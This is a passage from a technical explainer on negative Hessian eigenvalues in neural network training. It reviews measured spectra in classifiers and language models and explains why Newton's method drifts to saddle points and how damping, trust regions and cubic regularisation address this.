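The only critical point is (−3, 0). At (√2, 0) the slope along x is about 3.3, but the length of the gradient has a local minimum, and many searches that start nearby end there.

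They then ran 100 searches on a small network that compresses and reconstructs MNIST images. Only 14 reached a gradient small enough to indicate a critical point. Another 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest did neither. When they plotted loss against index at the most gradient-flat point of each search, they saw much the same rising curve as in 2014, even though most of these points were not critical points. The few likely critical points did not follow the curve. They had a low index and the same loss as a network with all its weights set to zero.

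Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, so we cannot tell how many of their points were critical. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that neural networks lack bad local minima. Frye and colleagues do not claim to have refuted that idea, but they cite theoretical work showing that bad minima exist for almost all architectures.

The measured eigenvalues are still valid despite this objection. At the points the searches reached, higher loss was associated with more negative eigenvalues, whether or not the gradient was zero. This fits the decomposition of H, since R grows with the network's errors. The objection also matters little for spectra measured at ordinary points during training, because those measurements don't require finding critical points.

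### Spectra of image classifiers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, measured spectra before and after training. They found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few scattered far from it. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed exact spectra for networks with a few thousand weights. In their main example, the number of large positive eigenvalues matched the number of classes. They attribute these outliers to G.

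Sagun and colleagues still found negative eigenvalues after training well past the point where the loss stopped falling noticeably, though these were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. When they widened the hidden layer from 10 units to 70, the large positive eigenvalues stayed about the same. The percentage of eigenvalues that were negative also stayed about the same, so their number grew with the network.

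*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) questions whether results from such small networks apply to those with millions of weights. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) shows that at least the negative eigenvalues persist at that size. It reports them in a classifier with 28 million weights after hundreds of passes through the training data, with a learning rate chosen from 100 candidates. Alain and colleagues studied the directions of negative curvature in more detail in 2019.

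Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian's spectrum while training ResNet-32, a classifier with about 460,000 weights, on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at the start but had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of training. The two-weight network changes similarly as gradient descent moves along the diagonal from (0.3, 0.3), where the smaller eigenvalue is −0.73, to points beyond (0.58, 0.58), where both eigenvalues are positive.

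By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the negative eigenvalues were small compared with the positive ones, as Sagun and colleagues had found. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, however, the total magnitude of the negative eigenvalues was close to that of the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449 on the paper's scale). Some of this near-equality may come from smoothing, which adds equally to both sides for every eigenvalue at zero. A second measure, which gives more weight to large eigenvalues and should be less sensitive to smoothing, was 0.025 for the negative side and 0.036 for the positive side, compared with 0.025 and 0.179 on CIFAR-10.

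Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may be an artefact of small datasets. A network can classify all of MNIST or CIFAR-10 correctly, but even a much larger one will not reach zero loss on ImageNet. This agrees with the link between R and the errors. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports a more direct test, in which the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss.

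### Spectra of language models

Language models do not fit their data exactly either, so they should keep some negative curvature. Three papers from 2026 measured it under very different conditions.

| Paper | Model | Lanczos steps | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | 150 million parameters, at three points in pretraining | 1,200 | 10 million tokens |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-3-1B, after pretraining and during low-precision training | 100 | 200,000 tokens |
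| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model | 10 | WikiText-2, in sequences of 64 tokens |

Meterez and colleagues computed the most detailed spectra. They trained their model on 3 billion tokens of web text and measured its Hessian spectrum after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, with full re-orthogonalisation. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, and the spectrum changed little between halfway and the end of training. The largest eigenvalues of H and G agreed closely, so R has little effect at the top of the spectrum.

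The two matrices differ more in the tail, where the eigenvalue at rank i falls roughly as i^−0.96 for G and i^−0.65 for H. A tenfold increase in rank therefore reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of about 9 for G but only about 4.5 for H. This suggests that R matters most among the small eigenvalues, although the error bands are wider for H.

Meterez and colleagues also measured the Hessian as rescaled by Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian were as large in magnitude as the positive ones when the model trained on batches of 64 sequences, and significantly larger with batches of 1,024. Because Adam divides by positive numbers, the rescaling leaves the number of negative eigenvalues unchanged, but it can greatly change their sizes. If Adam's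 estimate for a weight is 0.0001, a curvature of −0.001 along that weight becomes −10.

Almost all of this large negative curvature was in one type of layer, the first half of each feedforward block. The paper's proposed explanation is that some units there are nearly inactive, so their gradients are almost always zero and Adam divides by a tiny number. The rescaled spectrum may therefore reflect Adam's scaling more than steep drops in the loss itself.

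Li and colleagues estimated the Hessian spectrum of LLaMA-3-1B using 200 probes. In the pretrained model, the transformer layers had a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues, but the embedding layer had no negative ones. They then trained the model with its weights rounded to between 1 and 4 bits. With 3-bit weights, the share of eigenvalues they counted as zero rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps, while the shares of positive and negative eigenvalues stayed comparable.

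They conclude from the small gradient and indefinite Hessian that low-precision training gets stuck near saddle points. Frye and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a small gradient does not show that a critical point is nearby, especially when so many eigenvalues are close to zero. The evidence for negative eigenvalues is stronger than the evidence for saddle points.

The evidence is weakest for the largest model. Granziol and Juarev split the weights across many GPUs and had each GPU shift its share by ±εv, so no machine needed to hold the whole model. They found "extremely large negative eigenvalues" and infer that the model has not memorised the text, since the loss still falls steeply in some directions. They call the plot only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI used for training.

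The mismatch in data could matter a great deal. WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles, and the model may have trained on quite different text. The model also sees at most 64 tokens of context, which is less than usual. Both differences could increase its errors, and therefore R. The Hessian of the loss that OpenAI actually minimised might have negative eigenvalues of much smaller magnitude.

The numerical settings add to the uncertainty. Ten steps give at most ten Ritz values per probe. By the rule of thumb above, this resolves eigenvalues of an indefinite Hessian only down to about 1/25 of the largest. Granziol and Juarev did not re-orthogonalise, though this matters less in so short a run. They used ε = 10⁻⁴, which worked for Pythia-160M but is below the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² that their error analysis suggests for 32-bit arithmetic. They saw no obvious artefacts of low precision. Even so, the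 run is better evidence that the model has negative curvature on this text than of how much it has.

Granziol and Juarev's Pythia runs test the method more reliably. They measured Pythia-160M on text from its training data, in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and with full re-orthogonalisation. Using 30 times as much text barely changed the spectrum. The larger Pythia-1.4B gave consistent results for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. These runs support using finite differences on models of that size, but Granziol and Juarev discuss the spectra's isolated outliers, not the negative eigenvalues.

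### A cheaper measure that misses the sign

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature without Hessian-vector products. They take the optimizer's current update direction and find the smallest learning rate η_c at which a single step would increase the loss. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves the learning rate until it brackets η_c and then narrows the interval, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

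They used this method to study saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that sharpness kept rising during training. Earlier work had mostly documented this rise in small networks.

Critical sharpness cannot reveal negative eigenvalues, because it is never negative. At (0.3, 0.3) in the two-weight network, gradient descent moves along the direction of negative curvature, where the curvature is −0.73. A large enough step crosses the valley to the far side, where the loss rises again. The loss exceeds its starting value only when the step carries both weights past 1.38, which happens at a learning rate of about 3.96, so the critical sharpness is about 0.50.

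A related quantity, directional sharpness, can be negative. For gradient descent, it equals the curvature along the gradient. If it is negative, H has a negative eigenvalue, but H can also have one when it is positive. For example, if the gradient is split equally between eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 10 and −1, the curvature along it is 4.5.

Kalra and colleagues trained small GPT-style models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and found that directional sharpness rose in the same pattern as critical sharpness. Positive curvature therefore outweighed negative curvature along the updates. The Hessian could still have many negative eigenvalues in directions where the gradient is small.

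## What goes wrong when Newton's method meets negative eigenvalues?

Newton's method divides the gradient component along each Hessian eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue turns the step uphill in that direction, and one close to zero makes the step very large. The measured Hessian spectra of neural networks contain many eigenvalues of both kinds. As a result, Newton's method can converge to a saddle point that gradient descent would leave, and in experiments on small networks it usually does.

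### The step along each eigenvector

Along eigenvector i, the Newton step −gᵢ/λᵢ has the same sign as the gradient descent step −ηgᵢ if λᵢ is positive and the opposite sign if λᵢ is negative. When λᵢ is negative, the quadratic approximation of the loss along that eigenvector is a downward-opening parabola, and the Newton step moves to its top.

Under the quadratic model, the Newton step changes the loss by −½ Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. Every negative eigenvalue with a nonzero slope therefore contributes an increase. The initial slope of the loss along the whole step is −Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ, so the step can start downhill or uphill, depending on which terms are larger. Dividing by λᵢ gives the most weight to the eigenvalues nearest zero. Suppose the slope is 0.1 along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 10 and −0.01. Their contributions to the initial slope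 are −0.001 and +1, so the step starts uphill even though the positive curvature is a thousand times stronger.

Eigenvalues near zero can make the Newton step too long, whatever their sign. For a slope of 0.01, a curvature of 1 gives a step of −0.01, a curvature of 0.001 gives −10, and a curvature of −0.001 gives +10. A step of length 10 usually ends far outside the region where the quadratic model is accurate.

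### Newton's method on the two-weight network

On the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = w of the two-weight network, the gradient is w³ − w in each weight and the curvature along (1, 1) is 3w² − 1. The Newton step stays on the diagonal and replaces w with

w − (w³ − w)/(3w² − 1) = 2w³/(3w² − 1)

The first step goes from (0.3, 0.3) to about (−0.074, −0.074), and the second goes to about (0.0008, 0.0008). After the third, both weights are within about 10⁻⁹ of zero. The loss rises from 0.414 to 0.495 and then to 0.5, its value at the saddle. The quadratic model itself predicts a rise to 0.516 on the first step, so the increase doesn't come from an inaccurate model.

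Other starting points on the diagonal give very different results:

| Start | Curvature along (1, 1) | After one step | Loss before | Loss after | Final point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | −0.73 | (−0.074, −0.074) | 0.414 | 0.495 | saddle at (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | (−1, −1) | 0.281 | 0 | minimum at (−1, −1) |
| (0.57, 0.57) | −0.025 | (−14.6, −14.6) | 0.228 | about 23,000 | minimum at (−1, −1) |
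| (0.58, 0.58) | 0.009 | (42.4, 42.4) | 0.220 | about 1.6 million | minimum at (1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.92 | (1.11, 1.11) | 0.065 | 0.029 | minimum at (1, 1) |

The start at (0.5, 0.5) reaches a minimum only by luck. Its step begins uphill, passes over the saddle and lands exactly on the minimum on the other side. The starts at 0.57 and 0.58 lie on either side of the point where the curvature changes sign, so they jump in opposite directions. Both recover because the curvature is strongly positive where they land, but the start at 0.57 needs nine more steps after its jump to get within 0.01 of its minimum.

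Newton's method converges to the saddle from every start on the diagonal with both weights between −0.447 and 0.447. Each step multiplies the shared weight w by 2w²/(3w² − 1), which is smaller than 1 in magnitude whenever w² is below ⅕. Starts off the diagonal can also lead to the saddle. From (0.4, 0.2), the first step goes to about (−0.084, −0.042), already close to it.

A line search cannot rescue the step from (0.3, 0.3), because the loss stays above 0.414 all the way along it.

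### Why saddle points attract

The same thing happens near any stationary point θ* where the Hessian is invertible. Close to θ*, the gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*), so the Newton step is

−H⁻¹g ≈ −H⁻¹H(θ − θ*) = −(θ − θ*)

Newton's method solves the equation g = 0, which holds at minima, maxima and saddles. Near such a point x*, the gradient g is approximately H(x − x*), so H cancels in the Newton step −H⁻¹g, leaving approximately −(x − x*). The step therefore leads toward x* whatever the signs of H's eigenvalues. As a result, the method converges to a nearby saddle or maximum as readily as to a minimum, roughly squaring the error at each step.

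Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014) applied this analysis to neural networks in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*. They point out that dividing by λᵢ speeds up progress in nearly flat directions, where gradient descent takes tiny steps, but also reverses the step along directions of negative curvature, which lead away from a saddle.

In their 2014 follow-up paper, Dauphin and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute each step exactly. They compared stochastic gradient descent with a damped Newton method, choosing the damping from a small set of values at each update. Both methods appeared to get trapped near saddle points. On the smallest networks they did about as well as a third method, which divides by the absolute values of the eigenvalues, but they fell further behind it as the networks grew. Exact curvature with some damping was not enough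 to give Newton's method an advantage.

Near-zero eigenvalues can also prevent Newton's method from reaching any stationary point. Frye and colleagues ran a Newton-type method on a linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and convergence sped up sharply at the end, as expected. When they added a smooth nonlinear activation to the same architecture and used the same data, no run sped up this way, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger. They attribute much of the failure to the gradient-flat regions described earlier, and conclude that approximate methods such as K-FAC and Adam may be preferable to exact second-order methods even if the difference in computation is ignored.

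### Gradient descent at a saddle

Gradient descent moves toward the minimum from (0.3, 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step goes to (0.327, 0.327) and lowers the loss to 0.399. After 30 steps, both weights are within 0.01 of the minimum. Gradient descent is slower if it starts closer to the saddle. From (0.001, 0.001), the weights grow by about 10% per step and take around 60 steps to reach 0.3. From the same point, Newton's method lands within about 10⁻⁸ of the saddle in one step.

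Gradient descent can still converge to a saddle from special starting points. If w₁ = −w₂, as at (0.3, −0.3), the gradient points away from the origin, so gradient descent moves straight toward it. But any small departure from that line grows, so gradient descent from a random start almost never ends there. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves more generally that if the Hessian at every saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, gradient descent with a random start and a small enough constant learning rate almost surely reaches a local minimum or decreases the loss without limit. The proof does not cover saddles with a zero Hessian, such as the one at the origin in the three-layer example ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)².

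The theorem also doesn't limit how long gradient descent can take to escape a saddle. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, using the function x₁² − x₂² and a learning rate of ¼. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. If x₂ starts at 0.001, it exceeds 1 after 18 steps, and if it starts at 0.000001, it takes 35. On this function, Newton's method jumps to the saddle in one step from any starting point.

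A single saddle therefore delays gradient descent only slightly unless the starting point is extremely close to the saddle's line of attraction. Du and colleagues construct a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddles in turn, coming closer to each than to the one before. Each saddle takes longer to escape than the previous one by a constant factor, so the total time is exponential in d. Adding a small random displacement when the gradient is small makes the total time polynomial. Training on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data, already adds noise to every gradient, and this noise may have a similar effect.

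### Minibatches and the sign of small eigenvalues

Noise that helps gradient descent move away from a saddle harms Newton's method, which has to invert a noisy matrix. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) describes the minibatch Hessian as the full-data Hessian plus a random fluctuation matrix. For independently drawn examples, the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size only halves them. An eigenvalue smaller in magnitude than the fluctuations can easily have the wrong sign in the minibatch Hessian.

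In the two-weight network, suppose both weights are 0.9 and the training data are the earlier pair of examples, with targets of 0 and 2. The full-data Hessian has eigenvalues of 1.43 and 0.19, so it is positive definite. The Hessian of a minibatch containing only the example with target 0 has eigenvalues of 2.43 and −0.81, so the smaller eigenvalue has become negative.

This error is systematic. Minibatches make the smallest eigenvalue look too negative on average, because the smallest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never below the average of their smallest eigenvalues. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, explain the bias as regression to the mean. The directions in which one batch has its most extreme curvature are less extreme for other batches. In a trained image classifier, they found that batches of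 512 examples overestimated the curvature at the top of the spectrum about tenfold.

Inverting the Hessian magnifies errors in its small eigenvalues. Suppose the true curvature is 0.01 and sampling error shifts the estimate by 0.02 in either direction. The step should be −100 times the slope, but an estimate of 0.03 makes it −33 times the slope, and an estimate of −0.01 makes it +100 times the slope. The same error in a curvature of 10 changes the step by only about 0.2%.

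*Low Rank Saddle Free Newton* (O'Leary-Roseberry, Alger and Ghattas, 2020) gives a bound on the error that minibatch noise causes in a Newton step. If λ is the Hessian eigenvalue closest to zero, noise in the gradient can grow by a factor of up to 1/|λ| under this bound. The main term for noise in the Hessian grows as 1/λ², multiplied by the length of the gradient. When |λ| is 0.001, 1/|λ| is a thousand and 1/λ² is a million. These are worst cases, which arise only if the noise falls along the flattest directions, but the bound is infinite for a singular Hessian. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues conclude that Newton's method with minibatches is "an inherently unstable algorithm", regardless of how much computation it requires. They also consider line searches unreliable here, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the full data.

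Using a positive semi-definite matrix does not remove all of these problems. Tatzel and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and solved for the step with the conjugate gradient method. Along most of the search directions, the step computed from one batch had the opposite sign to the step computed from other batches. Since the curvature was positive throughout, the wrong sign came from the slope. The curvature was also overestimated, which helped by keeping the wrong steps short.

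Without damping, the single-batch runs improved the classifier at first and then diverged. The runs were stable when one batch was used to compute the directions and another to compute the step lengths, with about the same total computation. Noise can therefore make a second-order method diverge even when its curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so not every failure in minibatch training is evidence of negative curvature.

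### Rowan's experiments with the exact Hessian

In *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, Rowan (2025) argues that Newton's method fails in deep learning for a more basic reason than the amount of computation it requires. He trained very small networks with their exact Hessians, which removed sampling noise and approximation error.

His first example uses a function of two angles instead of a neural network. The angles specify a point on an elongated torus, a ring-shaped surface, and the loss is the squared distance from that point to the centre of the ring. The loss has eight stationary points: two minima at the nearest points of the surface, two maxima at the farthest points, and four saddles. In runs from 25 random starting points, Newton's method showed no tendency to converge to the minima rather than to the other stationary points. At one of the saddles it reached, the Hessian's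 eigenvalues were 1.6 and −0.7.

The main experiment fits the function 2sin(4πx) for x between 0 and 1, using a network with two hidden layers of 10 units. The activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, and the network has 140 weights and biases. The loss is half the squared error integrated over a grid of 100 points. Rowan's update is

θ ← θ − η(H + εI)⁻¹g

with step size η and damping ε both set to 0.05. Training stops when the length of the gradient falls below 10⁻⁵.

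In 9 of 10 runs, the network converged to an output of zero for every x. Adam fitted the target with the same architecture, so the network could represent it.

The zero output is a stationary point for a reason that also applies to larger networks. The output is a sum Σ cₖhₖ(x), where hₖ(x) is the activity of unit k in the last hidden layer and cₖ is its output weight. If every cₖ is zero, changing the earlier weights has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero. The gradient for cₖ is the integral of the error times hₖ. When the output is zero, the error is the target up to sign, so this gradient is zero if hₖ is orthogonal to the target (the integral of their product is zero). In the run Rowan describes in detail, nine of the ten units had become constant and the tenth resembled sin(πx) plus a constant. These are all orthogonal to the target, sin(4πx).

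The origin of the two-weight network is the simplest case of this saddle, with w₂ as the output weight and w₁ as the hidden unit's activity. The decomposition of H also explains why Rowan found most eigenvalues near zero at the larger saddle and the rest split about evenly between positive and negative. When every output weight is zero, R couples the output weights only with the earlier ones, so its nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs of opposite sign. G has low rank there because the hidden units compute few distinct functions.

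Rowan then tried to prevent the failure by helping the network represent rapid oscillations. One variant used sine activations, and another used Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of x supplied as inputs. He also trained physics-informed networks, whose loss measures how far the output is from satisfying a differential equation.

| Task | Network | Runs that ended at the zero output |
|---|---|---|
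| Fit 2sin(4πx) | hyperbolic tangent | 9 of 10 |
| Fit 2sin(4πx) | sine activations | 4 of 5 |
| Fit 2sin(4πx) | Fourier features | about half; most others did not converge |
| Solve u″ + 100sin(4πx) = 0 | sine activations | 5 of 5 |
| Solve a diffusion-reaction equation in two dimensions | sine activations | one example, no count |

Adam also solved the two-dimensional equation. The variants used looser stopping rules than the main experiment, with a gradient threshold of 10⁻³ for fitting and 1 for the differential equations. Frye and colleagues showed that a small gradient alone is weak evidence of a saddle, but Rowan also checked that the hidden units had become orthogonal to the target.

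Rowan does not fully explain why the method prefers this particular saddle. To estimate roughly how common saddles are, he generated 100,000 random symmetric 140 × 140 matrices, and none had eigenvalues all of one sign. He acknowledges that real Hessians are not random in this way. They divide into G and R, which is one reason to give the calculation little weight.

### Would a free inverse Hessian be useful?

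Rowan concludes that even if the exact inverse Hessian took no computation to obtain, "it would not be useful" for training. His experiments support this for the Newton formula as he applied it, but they do not show that the exact Hessian itself is useless.

The damping in those runs was probably too small. H + εI is positive definite only if every eigenvalue of H is above −ε, here −0.05 or −0.1. Near a saddle, Rowan's update multiplies the distance along each eigenvector by about 1 − ηλ/(λ + ε). If λ is between −ε and 0, this factor is greater than 1 and the weights move away from the saddle. If λ is below −ε, the factor is normally between 0 and 1 and the weights move towards it. Repeated convergence to saddles therefore suggests that the damped matrices were still indefinite, although if λ is just below 0, the weights move away so slowly that a run might stop before they leave the saddle.

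The two-weight network reproduces the failure with Rowan's main settings. At (0.3, 0.3), damping raises the curvature from −0.73 to −0.68, which is still negative, so the step still points uphill. Multiplying the step by 0.05 shortens it without changing its direction. The first step moves the weights to about (0.28, 0.28), and later steps continue towards the saddle. Damping above 0.73 would have turned the first step downhill.

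Rowan also doesn't describe a line search or any other test that would reject a step that raises the loss. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026) used such a test in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* and got the opposite result. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 128 points from a curve containing several frequencies. If a step lowered the loss, they accepted it and multiplied the damping by 0.8. If not, they restored the old weights and doubled the damping. Averaged over 100 random starts, this method reduced the loss considerably faster than gradient descent and Adam, both per step and in computing time.

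Riedl and colleagues also prove that, as the hidden layer widens, their damped Newton method approaches a limiting process that converges to zero loss. They divide the network's output by Nᵝ, where N is the number of hidden units and β is between ½ and 1. R then shrinks roughly as 1/Nᵝ, while the damping shrinks more slowly, as 1/N²ᵝ⁻¹. So for any fixed number of steps, the damped Hessian stays positive definite with high probability if the network is wide enough.

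A network this wide is the most favourable setting for Newton's method, because it is nearly linear in its weights and its loss is nearly quadratic. The theorem does not cover deep networks or ones whose hidden units change substantially during training. Riedl and colleagues also ran a damped Gauss-Newton method in the experiment, but they report an advantage only over gradient descent and Adam, so it is unclear whether the exact Hessian was better than G. Still, the result contradicts the claim that an exact inverse Hessian would be useless however little computation it required.

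Rowan's own torus example also supports this. Saddle-free Newton, which takes the absolute values of the exact Hessian's eigenvalues, reached a minimum from all 15 starting points he tried. An inverse Hessian available without any computation would supply those eigenvalues too, since it has the same eigenvectors and reciprocal eigenvalues.

The usual explanation for the absence of Newton's method from deep learning is that it takes too much computation. Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, writes that decades ago, when networks had only hundreds or thousands of weights, researchers did invert the Hessian and trained much faster than with gradient descent. He does not say how those optimizers handled negative curvature.

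Inverting the Hessian takes too much computation for large models, but it is trivial for Rowan's 140-parameter networks, so computation cannot explain why they failed. Because those networks are so small and their tasks so simple, the 9-in-10 failure rate is weak evidence of how often a large model would end at the same kind of saddle. But the Newton formula reverses the step along directions with negative eigenvalues in a network of any size.

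Rahimi's algorithm solves (H + εI)x = b exactly without forming H, in time proportional to the number of layers and to the cube of the layer size. For 1,000 layers with 100 weights and 100 activations each, it takes on the order of 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁵ for the direct method. The saving is much less useful for modern networks, which have far wider layers, and Rahimi has not yet reported any training results. Even where the algorithm is fast, it returns the exact solution whether or not H + εI is positive definite, so if ε is too small, x = (H + εI)⁻¹g can still give an uphill step.

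## How do damping, trust regions and cubic regularisation make the step safe?

Newton's method fails at (0.3, 0.3) because it divides the slope by a curvature of −0.73. The classical repairs add a positive number to every eigenvalue before dividing. Damping uses a constant, a trust region derives the number from a limit on the step's length, and cubic regularisation makes it proportional to the step's length. With the exact loss and gradient, each can guarantee progress, but all three slow movement in flat directions, where Newton's method helps most.

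### Damping

Levenberg-Marquardt damping, developed for least-squares problems in the 1940s and 1960s, replaces H with H + δI. The eigenvectors stay the same, and the step along eigenvector i becomes −gᵢ/(λᵢ + δ). The step is guaranteed to point downhill along every eigenvector only if δ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, which is 0.73 at (0.3, 0.3) in the two-weight network.

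| δ | Damped curvature along (1, 1) | Change in each weight | New value of each weight | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | −0.37 | −0.07 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −1.19 | −0.89 | 0.023 |
| 0.72 | −0.01 | −27.3 | −27.0 | about 265,000 |
| 0.74 | 0.01 | 27.3 | 27.6 | about 289,000 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| 1.12 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.397 |

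Too little damping can be worse than none. At δ = 0.72 the damped curvature is almost zero, so the step is very long and starts uphill. At δ = 0.74 it starts downhill but is just as long. The step at δ = 0.5 also starts uphill and gets close to the far minimum only by luck. Every δ above about 0.98 lowers the loss.

Too much damping is safe but slow. Dauphin and colleagues note that near a stationary point, the damped step moves a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ) of the way to that point along eigenvector i. If δ is 1, one step covers 99% of the distance to the minimum where the curvature is 100, but only 0.1% where it is 0.001. Reducing the distance a hundredfold in the flatter direction takes about 4,600 steps, whereas an undamped Newton step would cover all of it in one. A trained network has a great many eigenvalues near zero, so one strongly negative eigenvalue can require a δ large enough to slow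 progress in almost every direction. For very large δ, the step is close to −g/δ, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/δ.

### Line search

A line search keeps the direction p and looks for a suitable step size α. Many methods require α to satisfy the two Wolfe conditions. First, the loss must fall by at least c₁α|gᵀp|, which rules out steps that are too long for the progress they make. Second, the slope along p, initially negative, must rise to at least c₂ times its starting value, which rules out steps that are too short. Typical values are 10⁻⁴ for c₁ and 0.9 for c₂.

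Backtracking, the simplest line search, checks only whether the loss has decreased enough and halves the step until it has. At δ = 0.74, five halvings reduce the change in each weight from 27.3 to 0.85. This brings each weight to 1.15 and the loss down to 0.054. With a line search, the exact value of δ therefore matters less, provided that δ is large enough for the step to point downhill.

### Trust regions

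A trust-region method limits the step before choosing its direction. It minimises the quadratic model m within a distance Δ of the current weights:

minimise m(s) = gᵀs + ½ sᵀHs subject to ‖s‖ ≤ Δ

This problem has a solution even if H is indefinite, because the model cannot fall without limit inside a ball. Moré and Sorensen (1981), in *Computing a Trust Region Step*, base their algorithm on conditions that identify the solution exactly. A step s with ‖s‖ ≤ Δ is a global solution if and only if some δ ≥ 0 satisfies all of the following:

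- (H + δI)s = −g
- H + δI is PSD
- δ = 0 or ‖s‖ = Δ

If the best step is strictly inside the ball, the limit has no effect and δ is zero. If it is on the boundary, the model's downhill direction there, −(g + Hs), must point straight out of the ball. Otherwise, sliding along the surface would lower the model further. So −(g + Hs) = δs for some δ ≥ 0, which rearranges to the equation in the list. Given that equation, the model at any other step u satisfies

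m(u) − m(s) = ½(u − s)ᵀ(H + δI)(u − s) + ½δ(‖s‖² − ‖u‖²)

For every u on the same sphere as s, the last term is zero. Since s is the best step, the remaining term cannot be negative, so H + δI must be PSD. Conversely, if the conditions hold, neither term is negative for any u in the ball, so no allowed step is better than s.

The solution is therefore a damped Newton step in which Δ determines δ. At (0.3, 0.3) with Δ = 0.5, δ is about 1.50 and both weights move to 0.654. A smaller Δ requires a larger δ, which shortens the step and turns it towards the negative gradient, whereas a line search only shortens it.

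The method adjusts Δ by comparing the actual decrease in the loss with the decrease the model predicted. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives a standard rule. If the ratio of actual to predicted decrease is below ¼, divide Δ by 4. If it is above ¾ and the step reached the boundary, double Δ. Otherwise leave Δ alone. The method takes the step only if the ratio exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.1. Starting from (0.3, 0.3), the rule gives:

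| Both weights | Δ | Predicted decrease | Actual decrease | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.284 | 0.250 | 0.88 | accept, double Δ |
| 0.654 | 1 | 0.389 | −0.198 | −0.51 | reject, quarter Δ |
| 0.654 | 0.25 | 0.124 | 0.116 | 0.94 | accept, double Δ |
| 0.830 | 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.60 | accept, keep Δ |

The last of these is an ordinary Newton step, because H is positive definite at 0.830 and the step fits inside the ball. It takes both weights to 1.072, where the loss is 0.011.

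### The hard case

To find δ, Moré and Sorensen solve ‖s(δ)‖ = Δ, where

‖s(δ)‖² = Σ gᵢ²/(λᵢ + δ)²

If the gradient has a component along the eigenvector of λ_min, the most negative eigenvalue of H, the step length falls steadily from infinity to zero as δ rises from |λ_min|, so exactly one δ gives the length Δ. Each trial δ requires factorising H + δI, and their program needed only 1.6 iterations per step on average.

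The hard case can arise when the gradient has no component along the direction of most negative curvature. This happens in the two-weight network at (1.072, 1.072), where the gradient is along (1, 1). The curvature is 2.45 in that direction and −0.149 along (1, −1). H + δI is therefore positive semidefinite only if δ is at least 0.149. The step has length 0.087 at δ = 0.149 and gets shorter as δ increases, so no such δ gives a step of length 0.5.

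The remedy is to set δ to 0.149 and add enough of the neglected eigenvector for the step to reach the boundary. The weights move to about (1.36, 0.66), or to its mirror image, and the loss falls to 0.005. The same method escapes from an exact saddle, which damping cannot do. At the origin the gradient is zero, so the damped step −(H + δI)⁻¹g is also zero for any fixed δ that makes the inverse exist. The trust-region step still moves a distance Δ along (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

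### Cubic regularisation

Nesterov and Polyak (2006), in *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance*, replace the limit on the step's length with a penalty:

m(s) = gᵀs + ½ sᵀHs + (M/6)‖s‖³

If H has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic part can decrease, but at most in proportion to ‖s‖², while the penalty grows as ‖s‖³. The penalty outweighs this decrease for long steps, so the model has a lowest point however indefinite H is.

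The cubic term also grows with step length at the same rate as the bound on the quadratic model's error. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most K, the curvature along a step changes by at most Kt over a distance t. Integrating twice shows that the quadratic model is wrong by at most K‖s‖³/6. With M ≥ K, the cubic model plus the current loss is therefore never below the true loss, so any step that lowers the model lowers the loss by at least as much.

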